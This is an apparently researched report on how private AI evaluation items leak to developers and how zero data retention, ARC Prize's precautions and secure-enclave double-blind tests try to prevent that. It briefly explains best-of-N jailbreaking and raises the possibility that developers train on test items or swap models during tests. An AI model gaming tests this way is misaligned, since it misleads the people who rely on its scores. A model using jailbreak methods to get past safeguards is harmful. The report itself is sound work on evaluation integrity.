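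A developer can also use flagged prompts to improve its safety filters. Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* (2024) reported that Anthropic could use them to improve its abuse detection, though not to train the models themselves. This hardly matters for tests of a model's knowledge, but a test of safeguards also tests the filter. If the developer trained the filter on last year's flagged items, it could block the same items this year and still miss new attacks. The safeguards would then look stronger than they are, even though the language model never trained on the test.

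For a test to leak any other way, the developer would have to break its own terms, deliberately or by mistake. For example, an engineer might copy the wrong logs into a dataset.

### The early count of exposed items

The best-known count of leaked test items covers tests run through ChatGPT's website rather than the API. For *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024), Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues searched for papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between late November 2022 and early October 2023. They found 255, of which 212 were relevant. In 90 of the relevant papers (42 per cent), the researchers had used the website, where OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what users typed. Users could opt out, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these researchers had.

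The 90 papers exposed 4,714,753 samples from 263 datasets. Most dated from before OpenAI opened its ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023, but some researchers kept using the website until September, in several cases because it was free.

The total is a rough estimate. About 94 per cent of the samples, or 4.4 million, came from datasets that were treated as a whole, with no division into training and test questions. Only about 5.6 per cent, roughly 264,000, came from sets reserved for testing or development. When a paper didn't mention sampling, Balloccu and colleagues assumed its researchers had sent the whole dataset, which could make the total too high. It could also be too low, because it leaves out unpublished experiments and preliminary trials, and includes only the largest amount when several papers used different amounts of one dataset. It also excludes all API traffic, although OpenAI's policy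 allowed training on that too before March 2023.

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for private benchmarking from Microsoft Research, later described these items as having leaked through "APIs or interfaces", which makes the finding sound broader than it was. An evaluator that uses an API today, under terms that exclude training, is in a better position than the researchers in those 90 papers. The closest parallel to a private test is a small group of custom datasets that their creators had never released. Balloccu and colleagues point out that OpenAI may be the only other organisation that has them.

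The count can't show whether OpenAI trained on any of the samples. Balloccu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Aiyappa and colleagues in which ChatGPT, after updates, did better on benchmarks it had already seen. Training on users' prompts could explain this, but the updates could also have improved the model for other reasons. Neither Balloccu and colleagues nor Bucknall and colleagues report a case in which a developer trained on an evaluator's logged API prompts. ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* likewise acknowledges only a possibility of "limited leakage" from sending its semi-private tasks to outside APIs. It is documented that developers receive the items and often store them, but outsiders would find it hard to establish that a developer trained on them, because the evidence would be in the developer's own logs and training data.

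A developer that trained on users' prompts would find it hard to filter out the test items. Evaluators wrap their items in instructions, shorten them or reword them, so a filter that looks for exact copies of known benchmarks would miss many. Balloccu and colleagues doubt that any company could remove every test item.

### What the traffic gives away

A developer that discarded every prompt would still learn a good deal from the records it needs to run the service. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. Its controls on where customers' content is stored don't apply to system data.

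Suppose the developer keeps only the account name, time and length of each request. Over one weekend, an account in a testing institute's name sends 5,000 requests. They fall into roughly 500 groups of ten, and the requests in each group have the same length. Few ordinary customers send the same prompt ten times. From these records, the developer can tell who is testing, when, about how many items the test has and how many times each item is run.

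The order of the requests can also reveal which answers were right. Some harnesses save money by retrying an item only until the model succeeds. If the harness sends an item three times and then moves on, the third answer was probably right. A developer whose logs include the model's answers can build much of the answer key this way. The evaluator can prevent this by always running all ten trials.

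A test also leaves classifier results in the developer's systems. Anthropic keeps these results even for customers whose inputs and outputs it has agreed not to store. In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system that looks for patterns across a customer's related interactions. Staff can't read the interactions and see only the category and severity of an alert, but a run of severe cyberattack alerts would still show them what the institute was testing.

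A developer that can read the prompts can usually work out the method too. A dozen rewordings of one question suggest a test of robustness, and pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's name suggest a test for bias. The developer could also recognize the same evaluator's next test from the instructions and settings that accompany every item, even if all the items were new.

### Graders and hosted tools

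An evaluator often needs a second model to grade long answers. If that model comes from the same developer, the evaluator sends the developer another 5,000 requests, each containing the item, the tested model's answer, the rubric and often a reference answer. Balloccu and colleagues call exposing correct answers the worst case of leakage, and they found several papers that had done so, either in this way or by including solved examples in the prompt. The developer also has the grader's verdicts, so it can calculate the tested model's score before the evaluator publishes it.

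If an evaluator uses a rival's model as the grader, the developer under test does not see the answer key, but the rival receives the questions, the reference answers and its competitor's attempts. The evaluator may want to test the rival's model next. Running an open-weight grader on the evaluator's own computers avoids both leaks, provided it grades well enough.

Part of the rubric can leak through structured outputs, a feature that makes the model fill in a template, or schema, supplied by the harness. If an evaluator's grading schema has fields such as "names the vulnerable function" and "explains the missing length check", the field names reveal what the rubric rewards. Anthropic caches schemas separately from prompts for up to 24 hours after their last use, and warns health-care customers not to put patients' details in them because they lack the protection that prompts receive. OpenAI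 classifies schemas as system data.

Tools that run outside the evaluator's computers send parts of the test to other companies. A model with web search may copy a distinctive line of code from a test item into its query. If the model fetches a web page, the site's publisher may keep the address and other details of the request. A model can also use outside services through MCP (Model Context Protocol), a standard for connecting models to tools. OpenAI notes that each service applies its own retention rules to the data it receives, so an agreement with the developer doesn't cover these services.

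ARC Prize Foundation leaves web search off because it could leak semi-private tasks to the web. An evaluator of agents may not be able to do the same, since testing how well a model finds information online requires a search tool. The evaluator can at least run the other tools itself. With Anthropic's command-line and text-editing tools, for example, the model only writes the commands, and the evaluator's machine runs them. The harness must still return the results to the model, but no third company sees them.

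### Tasks that reveal their rules

An interactive task reveals more to the developer than a written question does, because the model has to act and observe the results, which show how the task works. In ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test, each task is a small game, and part of the challenge is to learn how the game behaves. Every move and its result pass through the developer's computers. After enough attempts, the developer's logs contain much of what someone would need to build a copy of the game.

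The same applies to a security task in which the model must break into a simulated network. The developer's computers receive the list of machines, the contents of every file the model opens and the response to each attack. Over ten trials, the model will probably explore different parts of the network, so the trials together reveal more of it than any single one.

The log of a successful attempt also contains a solution. Many such tasks end when the model finds a hidden password and submits it. If the environment replies that the password is correct, the log contains a confirmed solution, even though the answer key never left the evaluator's machine. The evaluator can hide the confirmation by making the environment accept every submission in the same way and checking the password later, but someone reading the log could probably tell that a password found in a directory called "secret" was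 correct.

### What the evaluator can still hide

An evaluator keeps the answer key, the scoring rule and the results on individual questions secret from the developer if it sends fixed questions, runs every trial regardless of the result and grades the answers on its own machines. It can also hide which questions count by including some that it never scores, perhaps 100 of them, which the developer could not identify from the traffic.

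A capable developer could reconstruct much of the answer key, starting with the answers in its own logs. If the model has a 70 per cent chance of answering an item correctly in each of ten independent trials, the correct answer appears at least six times in about 85 per cent of cases. The developer can therefore usually take the majority answer as the key. If the model is right only 30 per cent of the time, the correct answer appears that often in about 5 per cent of cases.

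The developer can most easily reconstruct the answer key for items its model already solves, but it has the least to gain from the key to those items. For harder items, it could pay experts or wait for a stronger model. Some items need no key. If the task is to write a program that exploits a flaw, for example, the developer can run the program and see whether it works.

The items would be useful for training even without answers. Balloccu and colleagues cite Shi and Lipani (2023), who found that further training on text from a test's subject area, combined with instructions for the task, improved a model's performance even though the text included no correct answers. An evaluator's prompts likewise combine an item from the subject area with instructions on how to answer it.

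The pass mark and the weights are harder to infer, because the items don't determine them. A developer that guesses them can check its guesses each time the evaluator publishes a score. If it calculates 62 per cent and the published figure is 55, at least one guess is wrong, but it can't tell which from a single number. Detailed results would make the error easier to find, because a separate score for each of ten topics would let the developer check its guesses on about 50 items at a time.

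## Can a promise not to keep the data protect the test?

The harness has to send the 500 items to the developer. If the developer has promised zero data retention (ZDR) and honours the promise, it doesn't store the items, so nobody can later copy them from a log into a training set.

### What the agreement covers

OpenAI grants ZDR only to customers it has approved, who must also accept extra requirements. It can apply to a whole organisation or to a single project, so an evaluator might have ZDR in the project that runs its tests but not in the one where its staff try out new items. With ZDR on, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers out of its abuse-monitoring logs, and the Responses interface doesn't store its own copy, even if the harness's requests have storage turned on.

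Even under ZDR, OpenAI may store what a customer sends through its interfaces for uploaded files, batches, fine-tuning, hosted agents and hosted evaluations. If an evaluator with a ZDR agreement sent its 5,000 requests as a batch, OpenAI could still store a copy of the test.

Even on the covered interfaces, OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can review and report them. It also reserves the right, after written notice, to make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer and store some or all of that customer's content. A security test looks like the kind of traffic that could lead to such a notice.

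The promise does not cover account details or usage statistics. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, advises business customers to ask whether "zero retention" includes logs, metadata and safety signals, and which country's authorities can access the computers. An evaluator should ask the same questions.

Never storing a prompt is safer than deleting it after 30 days, because a court can stop the deletion. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that a court hearing the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that were due for deletion, including some that users had erased. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR) because it had never stored their data.

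### Why the evaluator can't check

A model returns the same answer whether or not the developer stores the question. If the developer broke its promise, the evidence would be in a log, backup or debugging file on its own machines, where the evaluator can't look.

The evaluator could plant an item containing a distinctive invented detail and ask later models about it. A correct answer would show that the item had leaked, but a wrong one would show very little, since the developer might have stored the item without training on it, or trained on too few copies for the model to reproduce the detail. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, up to ten copies of a test barely changed a model's score.

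ZDR is therefore most useful against accidents. An engineer can't copy the wrong log if there is no log, and a later change in the developer's policy can't affect prompts the developer didn't keep. But a developer that wanted to cheat could break the contract, and the evaluator would probably never find out. ZDR also doesn't stop a developer from serving a special version of the model on the day of the test.

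### ARC Prize's defences

ARC Prize combines ZDR with several other precautions. Its first two tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consist of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. ARC Prize divides the puzzles by how far it lets them travel:

| Set | Who receives the tasks | Main use | Evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2 |
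|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Research and practice | 120 |
| Semi-private | Developers' APIs, under ZDR | Verified scores of commercial models | 120 |
| Private | A few trusted parties | Final scores in the ARC Prize competition | 120 |

*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". The set is used in a competition on the data-science site Kaggle, where teams submit their own programs. The best of 15,154 entries in 2025 scored 24 per cent. The best-protected set is therefore used to test competitors' programs, while the commercial models that most people want to know about are tested on the semi-private set.

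ARC Prize Foundation requires a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement from every company whose model it tests and signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It runs each semi-private test once instead of averaging several runs, which also means it sends each task to the company fewer times. It tells developers not to expect repeated tests while they improve a model. It selects commercial APIs only from companies that take in more than $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with so many customers needs a model that works on more than the test.

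The last precaution is to replace the test about once a year, so that a leak eventually stops mattering, but scores can rise a lot in that time. In late 2025 a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had reached 92.5 per cent. There is no evidence that leaked tasks contributed to the rise, but ARC Prize was sending the semi-private tasks to one company after another throughout those months.

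### Can the gap between scores reveal a leak?

ARC Prize also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Developers can train on the public tasks, so a model may do better on those than on unseen tasks of equal difficulty. If the semi-private tasks leak too, the model gains the same advantage on them and the gap narrows. For ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, ARC Prize says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones, so it expects higher semi-private scores even without a leak, and a leak would widen the gap rather than narrow it.

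Under its rules for verifying community submissions, ARC Prize accepts a score if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. It doesn't say that it applies these limits to commercial models, but they indicate how large a gap it considers normal.

Chance alone can easily produce a gap of more than 3 points. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 50 per cent on both sets of 120 ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and that its success on one task is independent of its success on any other. The standard error of the difference between its two scores is:

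√(0.5 × 0.5 / 120 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 120) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points

A model that had never seen any of the tasks would then break the 3-point limit about 64 per cent of the time.

This noise would hide a small leak. If 12 of the 120 semi-private tasks leaked and the model solved 95 per cent of those instead of 50, its expected score would rise by 0.1 × (95 − 50) = 4.5 points, less than one standard error. The expected rise would reach 12.7 points, the usual threshold for statistical significance, only if about 34 tasks leaked. Even then, the check would catch the leak only about half the time.

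Assuming the tasks are independent probably makes the check look more reliable than it is. If several tasks depend on the same trick, a model that has learned the trick solves them all, and the true standard error is larger. But the calculation also treats each set as a random draw from one large pool, whereas ARC Prize closely matched the difficulty of the two ARC-AGI-2 sets, which removes some of the random variation. If the model had a 90 per cent chance of solving each task in one half of each set and a 10 per cent chance for each task in the other half, the standard error would fall to 3.9 points. A model with no leaked tasks would still exceed the 3-point limit about 44 per cent of the time.

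The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 show that a single gap means little. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model, at its maximum reasoning effort, solved 114 of the 120 public tasks (95.0 per cent) and scored 90.4 per cent on the semi-private set, a gap of 4.6 points, which would break the limit. At the "high" setting, it solved 109 public tasks (90.8 per cent) and scored 88.3 per cent on the semi-private set, a gap of 2.5 points, which would pass. The standard error of each gap is between 3 and 4 points, so either could be due to chance.

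The limit can catch a system that has memorised the public tasks and does much worse on the others. But if the semi-private tasks leaked too, the two scores would move closer together and the system would be more likely to pass. Only tracking the gap over time could expose such a leak. This is somewhat more reliable than measuring the gap once, because the same sets stay in use and any accidental difference in their difficulty remains roughly constant. As models improve, however, both scores approach 100 per cent and the gap closes even without a leak.

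Chollet and colleagues describe another kind of overfitting that neither ZDR nor the gap check would prevent. If the public and private tasks are similar enough, a model trained heavily on the public ones will do better on both. They believe this is happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, though they can't tell whether developers intend it or how much it raises scores. Their evidence comes from the written reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize's harness sends the grids as plain numbers without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, yet the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers.

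### Anthropic's retention rule of June 2026

ARC Prize's system depends on developers agreeing to ZDR, and in June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offers them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned customers that the rule overrode their existing ZDR agreements and that they couldn't opt out.

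Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. A filter that checks each prompt and then discards it can't detect the pattern. A test of a model's safeguards can look identical to such an attack, because the evaluator may send the same request in dozens of wordings, ten times each.

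The rule did limit what Anthropic could do with the data. Forrester reported Anthropic's assurance that it wouldn't train new Claude models on the data. By default, no employee could read it. If the safety software flagged something, only a small group of approved reviewers could look, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access. For customers of Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the retained data stayed with the cloud company. Anthropic would delete data after 30 days unless its software had flagged it or the law required keeping it.

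ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another article in The Batch, ARC Prize said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. It had reason to decline, because storage is the one thing that a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement controls, and ARC Prize demands such an agreement from every other company. Still, 30 days of restricted storage might have added only a little risk, since the tasks would have passed through Anthropic's computers even under ZDR. ARC Prize continued to test Anthropic models that the retention rule didn't cover, including Claude Opus 5 in July.

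Larger customers also objected. Willing reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the new models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* quotes Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, who predicted that Anthropic would change course because "they'll see it in the revenue".

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a way to look for patterns of misuse while offering ZDR. Around 1 September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with the release of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR.

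### Storage that the customer controls

Both systems let the customer hold the stored copy while the developer's software searches it for misuse.

| | ZDR with Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Where prompts and answers stay | In storage that the customer controls | In the customer's own cloud account, if it chooses that option |
| What searches them | OpenAI's automated systems, across related interactions | Anthropic's automated systems, across a rolling window of traffic |
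| Who handles an alert | The customer sees all of it; OpenAI sees its category and severity | The customer's staff; the design requires no review by Anthropic's staff |
| State in November 2026 | A documented option for approved customers | In phased release to eligible customers |

Suppose the evaluator runs its security test under OpenAI's system. The model answers an item, and a copy of the exchange goes into the evaluator's own storage. OpenAI's software later scans that copy together with the evaluator's other requests and detects a series of attempts to write working exploits. It sends the evaluator a full alert and OpenAI a label for the type of activity, which OpenAI can use to decide whether to act against the account. The evaluator can then explain that it was running a test and decide whether to show OpenAI any of the items.

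OpenAI has a second arrangement with a similar name, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing. Under this one, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. OpenAI can impose this arrangement, among others, when it makes a model ineligible for ZDR. An evaluator that needs zero retention therefore has to check which of the two it has.

Under either company's system, the developer's software still reads the test, because it has to decrypt the prompts before it can search them, wherever they are. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes "Our employees can't see it" from "our systems can't see it". When that article appeared in August, neither company had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper, but the evaluator would also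 need proof that the developer is running the software it describes. Secure enclaves are meant to provide that proof.

Compared with 30-day retention, this benefits an evaluator by keeping the stored copy out of the developer's logs, where someone could add it to a training set by mistake.

Whether evaluators can get either arrangement is less certain. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that eligible customers may use ZDR with the Fable models for their "own internal business applications", and that Anthropic may change or withdraw the offer. It doesn't mention outside evaluators, and testing Anthropic's model to publish a score is hardly an internal business application. Customers can ask Anthropic to consider them, but the application form for its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that filling it in doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI likewise decides which customers to approve, so in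 both cases the company under test decides whether the evaluator can have the protection.

The 30-day rule also remains Anthropic's default. Unless a customer has one of the special arrangements, the rule applies to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added to its list of covered models on 9 November.

ARC Prize eventually tested Fable 5. By late November, its results page listed the model at 98.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, with no score for ARC-AGI-3. It also listed Fable 5.1, again without an ARC-AGI-3 score, and Fable 5.2, which scored 97.72 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The page doesn't give the test dates or the terms on which Anthropic handled the data. Since ARC Prize's policy requires zero data retention from every company, the most likely explanation is that Anthropic agreed to it.

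### Which model answered?

Evaluators who accepted the retention rule had another problem with Fable 5, because some answers came from a different model. Anthropic's classifiers checked each prompt for topics such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry before it reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own applications, a flagged prompt went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Through the API, the evaluator received a refusal and could count it as a failure or have the harness retry the prompt on Opus 4.8.

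Anthropic said the classifiers intervened in under 5 per cent of sessions. That average is of little use to an evaluator whose whole test covers a sensitive subject. Vals AI, a company that runs both public and proprietary benchmarks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. An evaluator with 500 security questions could have sent them all to Anthropic, where they would be stored for 30 days or more, and learned almost nothing about Fable 5.

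Vals AI published two sets of scores, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* compares:

| Test | Refused prompts retried on Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 93.18% (2nd place) | 55.56% (94th place) |

If both GPQA Diamond scores come from the same run, the difference of 37.6 points consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly. About two fifths of the correct answers in the higher score therefore came from Opus 4.8. Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6 per cent of the questions, and at most 44.4 per cent, because it answered 55.56 per cent correctly itself. The higher score describes what a customer gets from the two models together, and the lower one mostly reflects the classifiers, so neither measures how well Fable 5 can answer science questions.

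Scoring only the questions that Fable 5 answered itself doesn't solve the problem, because the questions the classifiers flag aren't a random sample. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for agents, the pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks that Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6 per cent on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over some or all of the work. The second rate may be lower because Opus 4.8 is weaker or because those tasks were harder. The size of the second group is also unclear. The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks, but if the combined pass rate of 22.0 per cent is a simple average over all tasks, Opus 4.8 took part in only about 15 per cent.

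Evaluators could tell the two models' answers apart only because Anthropic's software recorded the switch. Claude Code recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so an evaluator who read only the answers would have credited them all to Fable 5. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers at any time, so an unchanged model might later score differently on the same test. The problem was smaller with Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested the model before its release, still found that older Claude models produced about 4 per cent of the output across its index.

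## Can secure hardware hide the test from the developer?

Under a zero data retention agreement, the evaluator has to trust the developer's account of what happens to the test items. A secure enclave lets the evaluator check, because it hides its contents from the computer's operator and can show outsiders which software it is running. If the weights and the 500 items are brought together only inside an enclave, the model can answer the items but the developer can't read them.

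Trask and colleagues call this a double-blind evaluation, because the developer can't see the test items and the evaluator can't see the model's weights. The term comes from medical trials in which neither the patients nor the doctors know who is receiving the treatment. An AI developer is less blind than that, because it knows who is testing its model and when, and usually what the test is about.

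### How an enclave protects data

Whoever operates a computer can normally read everything in its memory. The operator can also claim to run one program while running another. An enclave protects against both with keys that the operator can't obtain.

The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so an operator who removed the memory modules would find only scrambled data. It creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys that key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in the protected memory.

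The chip uses a different key to prove what is running. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes a certificate for the matching public key. In a process called attestation, an outsider asks the enclave what it is running, receives a signed report, and can use the certificate to confirm that a genuine chip signed it. Someone could forge these reports if the secret numbers leaked or the manufacturer mishandled the keys it uses to certify its chips.

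Attestation identifies the software but doesn't guarantee it is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that accepts remote logins. An administrator could wait until the evaluator had checked the attestation report, then log in and change the program. A program could also copy the test items to an outside computer. An enclave therefore needs an operating system that doesn't support a keyboard, screen or remote login, and applications that can't freely send messages out.

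### How the evaluator checks the software

An enclave runs firmware, the core of the operating system, start-up programs, and the application that runs the test. A flaw in any of these layers could expose the test items, so the evaluator has to check them all.

The check begins as the enclave starts up. Each layer measures the next by computing its hash, or digital fingerprint, before handing over control. Any change to a layer changes its hash, and the attestation report lists all the hashes. The enclave also creates a temporary pair of keys at startup and includes the public key in the report. The evaluator uses this key to set up the encrypted connection for sending its test items. If the report didn't include this key, a dishonest machine could pass on a genuine enclave's report and receive the items itself.

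The evaluator needs to know which program a hash belongs to, and it can't tell from the hash alone. Reproducible builds solve this. The programmers publish the source code and a build process that always produces exactly the same file, so anyone can build the program and compute its hash. The evaluator can do this itself or rely on others. If the published hash belongs to a different program, one honest person can expose this by rebuilding the software and reporting the mismatch.

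The evaluator then requests a report and sends a random number that the report must contain, which rules out an old report from when the enclave ran different software. It sends its test items only if the signatures are valid and every hash matches the expected one.

Nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild the processor's microcode and security firmware, the lowest layers, so the evaluator has to trust Intel or AMD for those. Trask and colleagues argue that this adds little risk, since the same manufacturer already vouches for the attestation. The attestation report also includes the firmware's security version, so the evaluator can refuse a machine with outdated firmware. Because every customer's chip runs the same firmware, an operator can't install a special version to spy on one evaluator.

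### When both sides have secret code

An enclave can easily handle two parties' secret data if they are willing to show each other the program. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to find out who is richer without disclosing their bank balances. The millionaires start an enclave with a short program that compares two numbers, reports which is larger, and deletes everything. Both read the program, check that the enclave is running it, and then upload their balances.

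In an AI evaluation, the program may be secret too. The developer supplies inference code, which runs the model and may contain trade secrets about its design. The evaluator supplies evaluation code, which may contain its scoring rule. If neither side shows its code, the evaluator can't tell whether the inference code sends the 500 items out of the enclave, and the developer can't tell whether the evaluation code sends out the weights.

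Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code while restricting what those parts can do. Even an original model's code consists largely of ordinary operations, such as adding or multiplying large tables of numbers, which public libraries like PyTorch provide. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the hidden code calls only functions on an agreed allowlist, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator doesn't learn how the developer combined the operations, but it knows that the hidden code can only do calculations. The evaluator can hide parts of its own code in the same way, with an allowlist that also excludes functions that could reveal the weights.

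The allowlist doesn't limit what the hidden code puts into its results, so it matters who receives them. If only the evaluator gets the model's answers, a developer gains nothing by hiding test items in them. If the developer also gets a whole-number score from 0 to 500, that score can carry about 9 bits of information, roughly one character of text. If the developer gets complete answers or detailed logs, those could contain whole test items.

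### A double-blind test from start to finish

Trask and colleagues use PySyft, an open-source program from OpenMined, to manage the exchange. For the security test with 500 items, it would go like this:

1. The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the evaluator prepares its items and evaluation code.
2. One of them starts an enclave, perhaps at a cloud company, and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers over it.
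3. Both request an attestation report and check the software.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each uploads a mock, an imitation with the same format as the real model or test. The evaluator can then write and debug its program without the weights.
5. Both upload the real weights, items and code over encrypted connections, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary.
6. Each reads what it can see of the other's code, receives confirmation that the hidden parts keep to the allowlist, and approves or rejects it.
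7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to one or both of them, as they agreed beforehand.

The items and weights enter the enclave before the final approval, so both sides rely on PySyft not to run anything until that approval is given. This is one reason they check PySyft in step 3.

Even if an enclave hides the test items from the developer, the developer can still veto the test in step 6. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that in every use of OpenMined's software up to that time, the owners of the audited systems could refuse any question. The paper suggests that legislation could require companies to allow important research they would rather decline.

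### The 2024 trial

The first trial of this method for AI evaluation used a public model and public test data in place of confidential ones. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how OpenMined ran it in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as UK AISI was then called. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, stood in for one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a set of biology questions and answers, stood in for a secret government test.

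Each organisation kept its material and a mock version on its own server. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics processor (GPU) to support this kind of protection. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mocks and submitted it with rules for how the enclave could use the real material. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code. The enclave then ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

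Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Waiting for the transfer and the computation took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and discussion and approval took the rest, about 96 per cent. Beers and Toner give a looser figure of under two hours for the evaluation itself. Neither figure is a good guide to how long a real test would take, because legal review would take far longer if the model or test were actually secret, and running GPT-2 on five questions needs hardly any computing.

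Secrecy was also incomplete by design, since Anthropic could read UK AISI's evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's full architecture, which was public anyway. Participants said the process exposed too much technical detail and asked for something like the lock icon that browsers show for secure websites. The trial showed that a government institute and a developer could jointly approve a computation and have an enclave enforce their agreement, but not whether they would trust the enclave with real secrets.

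### The 2026 pilot

In the pilot that Trask and colleagues report, the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI used unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons that tests whether a model gives harmful answers on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed, so they were private in the strict sense when the test began.

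The enclave ran in Google's cloud on an Intel processor and a single H100 GPU, and Google sent the model's weights into it. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and had its own staff judge them outside the enclave, so it didn't have to upload a rubric or scoring code. This is simpler than the general method, in which the enclave can also run secret grading code and release only total scores.

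Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes the two tests as reaching the milestone that the 2024 trial had not, because organisations used enclaves to protect their actual secrets.

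Trask and colleagues give no scores for either test, so readers can't tell how safely the model answered or whether it did worse on unseen prompts than on published ones. That comparison would have given some idea of how much contamination the enclave prevents.

The paper states that the method adds less than 5 per cent to the computing work, but this figure comes from a 2023 post by NVIDIA, which makes the H100, not from the pilot. It names legal agreements and code review as the main obstacle, ahead of the cost of computing. That fits the 2024 trial, though neither project tested a large model under heavy use. Staff from the participating organisations wrote the paper together, so it is not an independent audit.

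### How blind was Google?

In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) state without qualification that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Trask and colleagues, who include all three, list several ways the pilot fell short of the full method.

The plan was to run the model using only functions from open-source libraries, so that AVERI could inspect the code or check it against an allowlist. Replacing Google's proprietary functions was too much work for the project, so AVERI knowingly accepted that some of the code would go into the enclave unchecked.

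Unchecked code could leak prompts accidentally. Commercial software often sends its maker error reports, which can contain the text that caused the error. Google's model server exchanged data with other programs through Unix domain sockets, which work only within one machine. That kept ordinary traffic inside the enclave, but wouldn't by itself stop a program from opening a separate connection to the outside.

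Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outside experts have validated the build process. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody without those keys can build an identical file to confirm that the expected hash matches the published code.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, so AVERI was relying on Google to confirm that Google's cloud was running the approved software.

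| Part of the pilot | What AVERI could rely on | What it had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Certificates from the manufacturers | Intel's and NVIDIA's hardware, firmware and handling of keys |
| Operating system | Open source code, published hashes and an outside review of the build process | That Google built the system from that code |
| Attestation | A signed report | Google's signing and verification services |
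| Inference code | The parts open to inspection | That Google's proprietary functions didn't send out prompts or answers |
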